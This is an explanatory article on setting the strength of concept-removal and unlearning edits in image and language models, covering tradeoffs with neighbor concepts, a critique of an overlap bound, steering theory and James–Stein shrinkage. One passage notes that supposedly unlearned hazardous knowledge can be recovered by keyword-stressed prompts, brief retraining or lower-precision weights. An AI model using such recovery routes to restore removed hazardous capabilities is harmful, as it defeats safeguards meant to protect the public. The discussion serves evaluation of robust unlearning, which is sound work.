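# Choosing how strongly to remove a concept from an AI model: shrinkage, risk limits and unequal costs

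## What the strength setting controls

Concept removal means changing a trained AI model so that it stops producing or using one thing it learned but keeps the rest. The concept might be a living artist's style in an image generator, or knowledge of dangerous biology in a language model. Deleting the relevant data and retraining from scratch would be a clean solution, but it costs too much for large models, so engineers edit the trained model instead. For almost every editing technique, someone has to choose at least one number that sets the *strength* of the edit, meaning how large it is.

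In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to erase "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, while keeping related concepts such as "donkey". One technique, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes the model to avoid producing the named concept. Afterwards, 80 percent of the pictures made from prompts naming a horse no longer showed one, and the model kept 81 percent of its earlier accuracy on related animals such as donkeys, ponies and zebras. But prompts that only hinted at a horse, by mentioning a jockey or a racetrack, still produced one about a third of the time. A harsher technique, STEREO, first searches for indirect prompts that still produce the concept, then suppresses those too. It removed the horse from every picture whose prompt named one and reduced the rate for indirect prompts to 7.5 percent, but the model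 kept 15 percent of its earlier accuracy on the related animals and 27 percent on unrelated objects.

In this example, horse is the *target concept* and donkey is a *neighbor*, a related concept that should survive the edit. Any concept someone wants to remove is likely to have neighbors. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests models on tigers after an edit to remove cats, on alligators after crocodiles and on espresso after latte. ESD's result is mostly *under-removal*, which leaves the target usable, while STEREO's is *over-removal*, which damages what the edit should have kept. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict between removing the target and preserving its neighbors to overlap inside the model, where other concepts also occupy an estimated 81 percent of the region of internal activity that belongs to "horse".

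However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of its strength, because ESD and STEREO are different techniques and the experiment ran each at a single configuration. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) handles this better by varying the strength of each technique that has a strength parameter and plotting each setting as a separate point. The points for a technique show its possible outcomes, and choosing a strength means choosing one of them.

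### Four families of edit

In language models the usual approach is to continue training, under the name *unlearning*. The engineer assembles a *forget set*, examples that define what to remove, and a *retain set*, examples that define what to keep. As Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, set it out, most gradient-based techniques then minimize one sum:

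L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The retain loss is ordinary next-word prediction error on the retain set. The forget loss is commonly the same error on the forget set with its sign reversed, so training makes that text less likely. The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum with α in place of λ. *SELECT* (2025) gives a version for image generators, which adds the distance between the edited model's response to the target and the old model's response to a substitute concept to λ times the change in the model's response to everything else.

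When the sign is simply reversed, the forget loss has no lower bound. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so training on the forget term alone never reaches a minimum. The learning rate and the number of training steps therefore also control the strength of removal, whatever the value of λ. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a common fix. Its formula, given in *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), compares the model's current probability for a forbidden answer with the original model's and has a parameter β. Differentiating the formula shows that the push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes rarer, and weakens sooner when β is large. When the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, the push still has 89 percent of its starting size at β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, but would have only 18 percent at β = 1.

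Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe two further variants. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text in random directions, while a retain loss holds its activity on harmless text in place. Task-vector subtraction overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Multiplying that change by a factor before subtracting it sets the strength directly. Zhang and colleagues use a factor of 1.

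*Closed-form weight editing* dispenses with the training loop. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat a layer of a language model as a lookup table that links a key (a subject, such as Michael Jordan) to a value (what the model has stored about that subject). Their method, MEMIT, solves a least-squares problem for a new weight matrix. In the notation of *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), with one letter changed, the matrix Ŵ minimizes

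μ · ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴK_E − V_E‖²

The first term measures how much the new matrix changes the layer's outputs for the old keys K₀. The second measures how far its outputs for the edited keys K_E are from the desired new values V_E. The multiplier μ is the *preservation weight*. Both papers call it λ, but it differs from the λ of the unlearning loss. A single formula gives the solution, which at large μ preserves the old outputs but writes the new values incompletely.

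*Linear concept erasure* works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, build on a method of this kind called LEACE. Among all affine transformations (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that leave no linear relation between the activations and the concept's label, LEACE selects the one that changes the activations least. To make the strength adjustable, they multiply the activations by

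A = I − β · P

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and P is a projection that picks out the part of an activation carrying the linear trace of the concept. Setting β = 1 removes that part in full, a value between 0 and 1 removes some of it, and β = 2 reverses it, which turns erasing a concept into switching it for its opposite.

*Activation steering* is simpler still. The engineer averages the activations on examples with the concept and on examples without it, takes the difference s, and adds α · s to the activations whenever the model runs. A negative α moves the model away from the concept. A variant meant for erasure subtracts each activation's component along s. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Linear erasure and steering therefore overlap, and they differ in practice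 mainly in how carefully they account for the natural spread of the activations.

Some settings change what an edit removes as well as how much. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) describes CARE, an image-erasure method that tilts the direction of removal away from features the target shares with a small bank of concepts to keep. The parameter γ controls the tilt. When γ is very large, the tilt disappears and CARE removes the raw target direction, including the shared features. Upman and colleagues call γ a shrinkage parameter because it regularizes a covariance matrix. In statistics more broadly, shrinkage means pulling any noisy estimate toward a fixed point, which adds some bias but lowers variance.

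### Which settings strengthen an edit

| Family | Setting | Raising it makes the edit | A value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | weight λ on the retain loss | weaker | – |
| Fine-tuning | learning rate, number of steps | stronger | 0.00005 and 200 steps for ESD (Wang and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | NPO's β | weaker | 0.1 (Lee and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning | factor on a subtracted task vector | stronger | 1 (Zhang and colleagues) |
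| Closed-form editing | preservation weight μ | weaker | 15,000 (Meng and colleagues) |
| Linear erasure | share β of the projection | stronger | 1 for full erasure (Gaintseva and colleagues) |
| Linear erasure | CARE's γ | stronger | 0.5 (Upman and colleagues) |
| Steering | size of the coefficient | stronger | 1 to 5 (Gaintseva and colleagues) |

Readers can't tell from a setting's symbol whether raising it strengthens or weakens the erasure. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), one of three weights labeled λ multiplies the erasure goal, so raising it strengthens the edit. In a test that erased 100 celebrities at once, raising this weight from 900 to 1,200 lowered recognition of the erased faces from 3.44 to 2.03 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on the faces to keep from 94.42 to 89.73 percent. *Z-Erase* (2026) instead uses a tolerance, ε, that limits how far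 an update may violate the preservation constraint. A larger tolerance permits a stronger erasure.

The same β can also have different effects in different models, so a setting that works in one may damage related concepts in another. β = 1 is defined as full erasure, but only in the sense that a linear predictor can no longer read the concept from the edited activations. Gaintseva and colleagues used LEACE at β = 1 to remove the horse concept from Llama-2-7B, a language model, and had a second model grade the outputs for horse content on a scale of 0 to 10. The score was 8.5, compared with 8.6 without the edit. At β = 3 the horse score fell to 0.2, but the cow score, measured on prompts about cows, also fell, from 8.4 to 3.3. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, β = 3 reduced the horse score to 0.6 and left the cow score at 8.3.

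### Three goals that call for different settings

Whether an edit is too strong depends on its purpose. One possible goal is to match the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. Lee and colleagues adopt this goal in MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. For the books, the retain set consists of fan-wiki pages about the same series, so the material to keep is closely related to the material to remove. MUSE scores six properties: verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, usefulness on retained material, and how well a technique handles large requests and repeated ones. The privacy test uses the model's prediction error to infer whether a text was in the training data. Unusually low or unusually high error on a forgotten text reveals that it was, so the target is the error the retrained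 model would have.

TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, makes this easy to see. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can teach a model about all of them, ask it to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent, and compare the result with a model that never met the forgotten ones. Zhai and colleagues ran the 5 percent version on Llama-2-7B and measured how much of the forgotten answers the model reproduced exactly. The original model scored 0.999 and the retrained one 0.667, since even a model with no knowledge of an author will get many ordinary words right. Their own technique reached 0.594. The table of results treats lower as better, but measured against the retrained model, 0.594 has gone too far. (Whether the retrained model deserves to be the standard is itself in dispute.)

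A second goal is to suppress or replace an output. A company that wants its image generator to stop drawing a cartoon character has no reason to care what a retrained generator would draw. Removing the character more strongly than necessary does no harm in itself, so only damage to other outputs limits the strength. Fact editing has a similar aim. In CounterFact, the standard collection of test cases, an editing method has to insert false facts, which a model could not have known beforehand. The tests check whether the new answer appears, whether it survives rephrasing and whether similar subjects keep their old answers. In an example from Meng and colleagues, Kobe Bryant should still play basketball after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to 2,000 CounterFact cases one after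 another, the score for keeping the answers about similar subjects declined steadily, so a strength that looks harmless for one edit may do harm over a long series.

Removing a capability is more demanding. The usual benchmark is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A successful edit lowers accuracy on these questions while preserving general knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) separates tasks like this from TOFU and MUSE because the aim is to erase a broad body of knowledge with no defined set of training documents behind it, so there is no obvious retrained model to match. The edit must also withstand people trying to recover the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that much supposedly unlearned knowledge came back when a prompt stressed the relevant keywords. That might be tolerable in a product that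 only needs to avoid an embarrassing output, but not for pathogen design. *OpenUnlearning* therefore includes tests that briefly retrain the edited model or store its weights at lower precision, to see whether the knowledge returns. An edit meant to survive such attempts will probably need more strength, and the model's owner may have to accept more damage to neighboring concepts.

### What would make a setting defensible

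Naming the goal narrows the choice of strength but doesn't determine it. Anyone defending a particular strength would need to state a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and a distribution of cases, which gives the expected frequency of each kind of request. Together these define the *risk* of a setting, which is its expected loss. They would also need an estimate of that risk that someone else could check.

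The horse experiment shows how much the choice depends on the first two. Going from ESD to STEREO prevents 26 leaked horses per hundred prompts that hint at a horse, but it spoils about 66 more of every hundred neighbor pictures that the unedited model would have got right. If we ignore damage to unrelated objects and assume that the two kinds of request are equally common, STEREO is better only when a leaked horse does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a spoiled neighbor picture. If requests for neighbors are nine times as common, the break-even ratio rises to about 23. A hobbyist site and a company under a court order could therefore reasonably choose different edits given the same measurements.

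ESD's leakage rate of 33.5 percent is based on roughly 200 pictures, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 40 percent. An automatic classifier judged the pictures, and Wang and colleagues built the hinting prompts from words that often accompany horses in image captions. Prompts from real users, including determined ones, could give a different rate. Can any method of choosing the strength, whether based on statistical theory or testing, reliably estimate the risk for the requests the edited model will actually receive?

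## How the target and its neighbors respond as strength rises

To estimate the risk of a setting, an engineer has to know how each increase in strength affects the target and its neighbors. Two theoretical results from 2026 address this. The first is a proposed floor, the minimum disturbance to other concepts that any edit must cause if it removes the target to a given degree. The second describes the curve of a language model's response as a single steering coefficient increases. The floor is less certain than its proof makes it seem, and the curve varies from prompt to prompt.

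### A proposed floor under the damage

Wang and colleagues derive the floor from the internal activity of an image generator. They pick one cross-attention layer, where the prompt influences the picture, and one generation step. For each prompt, they average the layer's output at that step into a single vector. A concept's *activation region* is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show that concept, plus a margin around it. The overlap coefficient κ is the fraction of the target region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

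Removal is *ε-robust* if no prompt, however indirect, makes the edited model draw the target with probability above ε. An edit achieves *γ-preservation* if it moves the vectors of prompts about other concepts by less than γ on average, with every other concept counting equally. (This γ has nothing to do with the γ in CARE.)

The proof depends on two stated assumptions. The first is smoothness, meaning that when an activation moves, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most L times the distance moved. The second is that robust removal moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, which already follows from the first.

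Take a prompt that always produces a horse. After ε-robust removal it produces one with probability at most ε. The probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε, so the activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts about other concepts that land in the shared part of the region must, according to the proof, move just as far. If they make up at least a fraction κ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement is at least κ times that distance:

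γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

More thorough removal means a smaller ε and a higher floor, and κ sets how steeply the floor rises. If ε is set to each method's rate of indirect leakage in the horse experiment, STEREO's floor is about 39 percent higher than ESD's, but STEREO lost more than four times as much accuracy on neighbors. Although the floor and the accuracy loss are in different units, the floor seems unlikely to explain most of STEREO's damage to neighbors.

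### Gaps in the proof

The step that begins with "if" is the weakest, because κ is a share of the target's region while γ is an average over prompts about other concepts, and the two can be very different. Suppose a model represents 1,000 other concepts, one of which occupies exactly the same region as the target while the other 999 lie elsewhere. Then κ = 1, but only one in a thousand prompts about other concepts falls in the shared region, so the argument supports a floor a thousand times lower than the formula gives.

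Wang and colleagues close this gap in an appendix by assuming that the share of prompts is at least κ, a condition they name "mass-volume regularity". They state that it holds when each concept's activations spread roughly evenly over its region, but in the 1,000-concept example the condition can fail even when the activations spread perfectly evenly. In their vocabulary, horse has seven neighbors among the 64 other labels. If every prompt about those seven fell in the shared region and no other prompt did, the share would be 11 percent, compared with an estimated κ of 81 percent. Replacing κ with a measured share of prompts would fix this step, and their activation samples would allow a rough estimate of that share.

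The proof also doesn't show that a donkey prompt has to move if it never produces a horse. Robust removal requires movement only through a fall in the probability of drawing a horse, which is already zero for such a prompt. The proof includes these prompts by extending the required movement into the margin around the horse region "by continuity". But under the smoothness condition, a prompt that never produces a horse must be at least 1/L away from one that always does, and the guaranteed movement shrinks to zero over that distance.

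Even a valid lower bound on γ would guarantee only a minimum amount of movement in the activations, not a minimum amount of damage to the pictures. The smoothness condition implies that a picture can't change much unless the activation moves, but an activation could move a long way and leave the picture intact. The horse experiment showed the reverse mismatch. STEREO moved the activations for unrelated prompts (castles and cars) the least of six methods, yet it heavily damaged pictures of other unrelated objects.

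It is still true that if some prompts about other concepts also tend to produce the target, removing the target completely must change the model's responses to them. But this isn't enough to calculate how much neighbor damage a given removal rate makes unavoidable. κ might predict which targets are hard to remove without damaging their neighbors, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

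Wang and colleagues ran thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with horse, dog, cat, bear and castle as targets. To find neighbors, they listed ten plausible relatives of each target and three unrelated concepts, and ran 50 prompts for each. They kept the relatives whose average activation was closest to the target's. They then estimated κ as the share of the target's 50 activations that were about as close to some neighbor's activation as the target's activations typically are to each other. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

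The table gives averages over the five targets for eight of the methods. "Target removed" is the percentage of pictures that no longer show the target when the prompt names it, and "neighbors kept" is accuracy on neighbor prompts as a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

| Method | Type of edit | Target removed | Neighbors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form weight edit | 80.6 | 88.6 |
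| SEOT | change to the prompt's embedding | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | fine-tuning of selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| CPE | small trained gates | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SLD | guidance during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | fine-tuning against adversarial prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90 on removal and above 80 on neighbors. This is good evidence that the conflict between the two is widespread, since several of these methods were built to protect other concepts. It is much weaker evidence of a hard limit, because each method ran at only one configuration. STEREO can't be close to any limit that applies to all methods, because SLD leaked less through indirect prompts (0.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for STEREO) and kept more than three times as much accuracy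 on neighbors.

STEREO shows the predicted relation to κ. It kept less neighbor accuracy for targets with higher estimated overlap: 31.96 percent for castle, 27.60 for cat, 14.71 for horse, 13.75 for bear and 1.81 for dog. ESD shows no such order. Its best result on neighbors, 93.51 percent, was for dog, the target with the most overlap. One reason is that the actual strength of ESD's removal varied widely between targets even when its settings were fixed. With the same learning rate and 200 steps, it removed the cat from 66 percent of pictures and the bear from 94.5 percent.

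Five more targets, tested with four methods, cover the range of overlap (κ) between castle and the animals. Average neighbor preservation fell in the predicted order, from 65.0 percent for snake (κ about 0.37) to 58.8 percent for car (0.83), but a drop of about six points is small for such a large difference in overlap.

The interpretation of these results also depends on which concepts counted as neighbors. The five neighbors of dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs. Most of horse's estimated overlap came from mares, which alone cover 78 percent of its samples, whereas donkeys cover 41 percent. A company that wants its generator to stop drawing dogs would count a missing labrador as a success, so STEREO's 1.81 percent is close to what it wants. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the generator could still draw wolves or foxes.

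Wang and colleagues also tested the bound in its own units by measuring how far the edits moved neighbor activations. With STEREO, the average distance was 75.9 for castle and 257.0 for dog, and the rank correlation with κ over the five targets was 0.90. However, they measured distance and κ at different layers. At the layer used for distance, castle's estimated overlap (0.39) is slightly higher than cat's (0.36), although STEREO moved cat's neighbors three times as far. Using that layer for both κ and distance lowers the rank correlation to 0.60, and with five targets neither correlation is precise. The constant L is even less certain. Their direct test gave 0.174, while solving the bound for L at STEREO's distances gives about 0.0034. The estimates differ partly because the two measurements put activations on different scales.

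The estimate of κ depends on the generation step at which it is measured. For the target "castle", it is 0.77 at an early step and 0.27 at the middle step used in the study, though the ranking of targets is mostly stable. All the targets are objects, so artistic styles, real people and harmful content remain untested.

The evidence from other models is thin. The test on SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, covered only ESD on three targets. Neighbor preservation again fell as overlap rose, from 90.9 percent for cat to 85.0 for castle and 77.1 for dog. The cat and castle edits removed the target from 99 and 91 percent of pictures, so both passed the marks of 90 percent removal and 80 percent preservation, at overlaps of 0.65 and 0.72. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the only published single-target results to pass both marks were for castle and snake, at overlaps of 0.27 and 0.37. An overlap cutoff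 learned on one model therefore doesn't carry over to another.

On FLUX, a generator with a different architecture, ESD kept only 36 to 41 percent of the accuracy on neighbors but more than 95 percent on unrelated objects. The estimate of κ fails on FLUX, where it comes out near 1 even for airplanes and teapots. κ may help an engineer rank targets by difficulty within one model, but it can't determine what strength to use.

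### What happens as a steering coefficient grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study how the effects of a single edit change with its coefficient α. They use a simplified language model in which every concept is its own set of words, every context contains words from only one concept, and the trained model reproduces the frequencies in the data exactly. The steering vector is the usual difference between average activations. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match fixed lists of words.

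Under these assumptions the steered probability of a next word z after a context c is proportional to

p(z | c) · exp(α · M(z))

where M(z) is the word's average log-probability after the contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contexts without it. As α rises, a word gains probability for as long as its M is higher than the average M of the model's current predictions. But steering keeps pushing that average up, and it overtakes one word after another. Most words therefore rise, peak and fall. Words that belong to the steered concept peak later than the others, and only those with the highest M keep rising forever. The average starts from a different value in each context, so the same word peaks at a different α in each context.

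For removal, α runs in the negative direction. Suppose a model knows three words, "horse", "donkey" and "truck". Each has a probability of 60 percent in its own contexts and 20 percent in those of the other two. The steering vector is the average activation on horse contexts minus the average on truck contexts. The formula then gives these probabilities, in percent:

| Strength (−α) | "horse" in horse contexts | "donkey" in horse contexts | "donkey" in donkey contexts |
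|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 38.8 | 22.4 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 47.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

As strength rises, the probability of "donkey" increases slightly before falling in horse contexts, but it falls from the start in donkey contexts. A test that used only horse prompts would therefore show no harm to donkeys at a strength of 0.5, or even 1, while the model was already getting worse on prompts about donkeys. Overlap isn't the only cause of over-removal, since "donkey" loses probability here even though it shares nothing with "horse" in this model. All the probability moves toward "truck", the word that the steering vector happens to favor.

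A further theorem shows that the combined probability of the steered concept's words rises with α along an S-shaped curve. Another shows that cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error, grows with the square of α near zero, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples the increase. There is no linear term because the unsteered model has fitted its data perfectly and is already at the minimum error. At very large strengths in a real transformer, normalization makes the steering vector overwhelm the prompt, so the output no longer depends on what the user wrote and the error levels off.

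Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, using twelve traits and topics such as evil, joy and medicine. Among the words that become most likely at a very large strength, most had a probability that peaked as predicted, and a few kept rising. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions came from settings where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. Prediction error on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at the extremes.

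These tests support the general shapes, but they don't show that the formula can predict the best coefficient for a given model. In the intermediate layers, the words that came to dominate were generally not the ones with the most extreme log-odds. The experiments also concentrated on adding a trait, so they support the removal case less directly.

The moving peak is the main difficulty in choosing a single global coefficient. A value strong enough for the prompts that most evoke the target also applies to every prompt about a neighbor, where a weaker value or none would be better. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the coefficient to the prompt but leave the rule for doing so to future work. For a fixed coefficient, they propose finding the largest value at which the output hasn't yet degenerated, then searching below it for the value that best achieves the intended change while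 keeping a quality measure, such as cross-entropy, within a budget. This is a sensible way to narrow the search, but donkeys take up so little of a million tokens of web text that a model could lose the concept entirely and stay within the budget. The budget would have to cover neighbors separately, as limits on acceptable damage can.

### Changing the substitute or the direction

In the three-word example, no coefficient removes "horse" without harming "donkey" in donkey contexts, but a different steering vector does. If the engineer builds the vector by subtracting the average over both truck and donkey contexts, a strength of 2 lowers "horse" to 5.3 percent in horse contexts and raises "donkey" to 74.3 percent in donkey contexts. The increase in "donkey" is also a distortion, but the edit no longer suppresses the word. Two image-editing papers report gains from the same kind of change.

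*SELECT* calls the substitute concept an anchor. It tested ten targets, changing only the anchor and keeping the algorithm and all its settings fixed. It measured how much of the model's original response disappeared, both for the target and for nearby concepts. The table shows the averages, in percent, with examples for the target "cat".

| Type of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Target response lost | Neighbor response lost |
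|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Generic | animal, empty text | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| Sibling | rabbit, wolf | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Unrelated | chair, airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 |

Sibling anchors belong to the same broad category as the target but exclude its defining features. They removed more of the target than generic anchors did and damaged neighbors less. Raising the strength with a generic anchor would probably remove more of the target but also do more damage, so it couldn't match sibling anchors on both. The comparison with unrelated anchors is less clear, because unrelated anchors removed more of the target and also did more damage. Sibling anchors caused less damage per unit of removal (0.15 compared with 0.18), but nobody raised their strength until they removed as much as unrelated anchors.

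The full *SELECT* method picks a sibling anchor automatically and adds other siblings to the retain set. Over nine objects, it reduced the rate at which a classifier still recognized the target from 35.6 percent, with a fixed generic anchor, to 0.5 percent. Accuracy on neighbors rose from 91.6 to 92.5 percent. That comparison changed both the anchor and the retain set, so the improvement can't be attributed to the anchor alone. In a test on celebrities, the retain set stayed the same. With one editing algorithm, recognition of the erased faces fell from 24.2 to 12.7 percent, and accuracy on the faces to keep fell from 89.3 to 88.7 percent. With another, recognition fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent and accuracy from 79.0 to 76.9 percent. A better anchor can improve the tradeoff between erasing the target and preserving its neighbors, but it doesn't eliminate it. The method also chooses each target's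 anchor independently, and it redirects cats to dogs and dogs to cats, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to remove both.

CARE changes the direction of the edit instead. It builds on AdaVD, which represents the target as a vector inside the cross-attention layers and subtracts each activation's component along that vector. The vector for Bruce Lee, for example, also contains features common to faces in general. Upman and colleagues tilt the direction away from such shared features by an amount that depends on γ. If λ measures how prominent the concepts to keep are along a given direction, CARE scales the target vector's component along it by γ/(λ + γ), relative to a direction those concepts don't use. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the removal direction keeps only a third of the shared component.

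The main measures are CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches a name, and FID, which measures how much a set of pictures differs from the unedited model's. When Bruce Lee was erased, the CLIP score for his name was 20.67 with AdaVD and 18.42 with CARE, so CARE removed more. FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.11 with AdaVD and 5.89 with CARE, so CARE also changed those pictures less. Making AdaVD weaker or stronger would normally improve one of these numbers and worsen the other.

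The gains were not universal. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD, so CARE removed less of him. FID and CLIP scores can also give conflicting results on preservation. When CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was better than with AdaVD, but his CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, half as much as Snoopy's, while with AdaVD it barely changed. SpongeBob's CLIP score with CARE was 27.24 when Snoopy and Mickey were erased together, so the low value may be an error, but as published it counts against the claim that CARE left SpongeBob intact.

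The effect of removal also depends on which concepts are protected. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, protecting closely related concepts weakened the removal and increased the disturbance to Tom Cruise, apparently because the protected features included some of Bruce Lee's own.

CARE still requires someone to choose γ. In the same smaller test, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was about 30 at γ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, almost the same as without an edit. An engineer who chose 0.10 to be cautious would have preserved Tom Cruise very well but failed to remove Bruce Lee. Removal was strongest at γ = 0.20, where the score fell to 17.19. Larger values made removal slightly weaker and disturbed Tom Cruise more, with FID rising from 6.53 at γ = 0.20 to 10.06 at γ = 1.

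## What shrinkage theory proves

Setting the strength from test results means relying on noisy measurements. Statisticians have studied for decades how far to trust such measurements when there are many of them. Their theory is about estimating unknown numbers, and whether it also applies to model edits is a separate question. Its central result is a formula for how far to pull a set of measurements toward a fixed point, with a proof that the pull reduces their total expected error.

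### Estimating many means at once

Suppose we measure each of p unknown numbers m₁, …, m_p once. Each measurement x_i equals m_i plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and known variance σ². We want to estimate all the m_i, and the loss is the total squared error, the sum of (estimate − m_i)² over all p numbers. The obvious estimate of m_i is x_i. The risk (expected loss) of this raw estimate is pσ², whatever the m_i are.

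With one or two means, no other estimator does at least as well for every possible set of true values and better for some. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that this is no longer true with three or more. Five years later James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit estimator whose risk is lower than that of the raw measurements for every set of true means, provided p ≥ 3:

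m̂_i = (1 − (p − 2)σ² / ‖x‖²) · x_i

Here ‖x‖² is the squared length of the measurements, x₁² + … + x_p². The formula multiplies every measurement by the same factor, which pulls all of them toward zero. With p = 10, σ² = 1 and ‖x‖² = 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. A measurement of 2 becomes 1.2, and a measurement of −1 becomes −0.6.

The factor is negative when ‖x‖² is below 8, which happens about 37 percent of the time if all ten true means are zero. At ‖x‖² = 5 the factor is −0.6, so every estimate has the opposite sign to its measurement. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, give this problem as the reason for a modified rule. The modified rule, called the *positive-part* version, replaces any negative factor with zero, and its risk is even lower for every set of true means.

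Stein explained that shrinking helps because the vector of measurements is too long. Random errors add pσ² to its squared length on average, so in the example about 10 of the 20 units are probably noise. If we knew the true squared length ‖m‖², the best common factor would be ‖m‖²/(‖m‖² + pσ²). A larger factor would keep too much noise, and a smaller one would discard too much of the true values. The James–Stein factor estimates this ideal from the same measurements it shrinks. With only one or two measurements, ‖x‖² varies too much for the estimate to be useful.

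The gain depends on how close the true means are to the point the formula pulls toward. For ten means and σ² = 1, the raw risk is always 10. James and Stein's exact expression gives a risk of 2 if all the true means are zero, 6.2 if ‖m‖² = 10, and 9.4 if ‖m‖² = 100. The risk approaches 10 as the means move away from zero but never reaches it.

A fixed factor lacks this protection. Halving every measurement would give a risk of 5 at ‖m‖² = 10, which is lower than James–Stein's, but a risk of 27.5 at ‖m‖² = 100. The James–Stein rule avoids this increase because a mean far from zero produces a large ‖x‖², which brings the factor back toward 1.

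### Learning the prior from the measurements

The same formula has a Bayesian derivation, which Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out. Suppose the true means are themselves random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². This distribution is the *prior*. Each measurement then has a total variance of τ² + σ², of which τ² comes from real differences between the means and σ² from error. The best estimate of m_i under squared error is its average value given the measurement:

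E[m_i | x_i] = τ²/(τ² + σ²) · x_i

The factor is the share of the variance that reflects real differences. If σ² is much larger than τ², most of the variation in the measurements is noise, and the estimates should stay close to zero. Koenker and Gu describe how the statistician Stephen Stigler pictured this, using a scatter plot with the measurements on the horizontal axis and the true means on the vertical one. The regression line gives the best prediction of each true mean, and measurement error makes its slope less than 1. Nobody can draw the plot because the true means are unknown, but the slope depends only on τ² and σ².

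Usually τ² is unknown too, but it can be estimated from many measurements. Under the prior, ‖x‖² is (τ² + σ²) times a chi-square variable with p degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of that variable has mean 1/(p − 2). The expected value of (p − 2)σ²/‖x‖² is therefore σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 1 minus the factor above. Replacing σ²/(τ² + σ²) with (p − 2)σ²/‖x‖² gives the James–Stein estimator, including the p − 2. In the example, a factor of 0.6 corresponds to τ² = 1.5.

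This is an *empirical Bayes* method, because it estimates the prior from the data. If τ² is 1.5, the average risk for ten means is 10 for the raw measurements, 6.8 for James–Stein and 6.0 if τ² is known. James–Stein therefore gets most of the benefit of knowing τ², even though ten measurements give only a rough estimate of the factor. The right value is 0.6, and the estimate falls between 0.19 and 0.83 in nine out of ten samples. With a hundred measurements, that range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.68.

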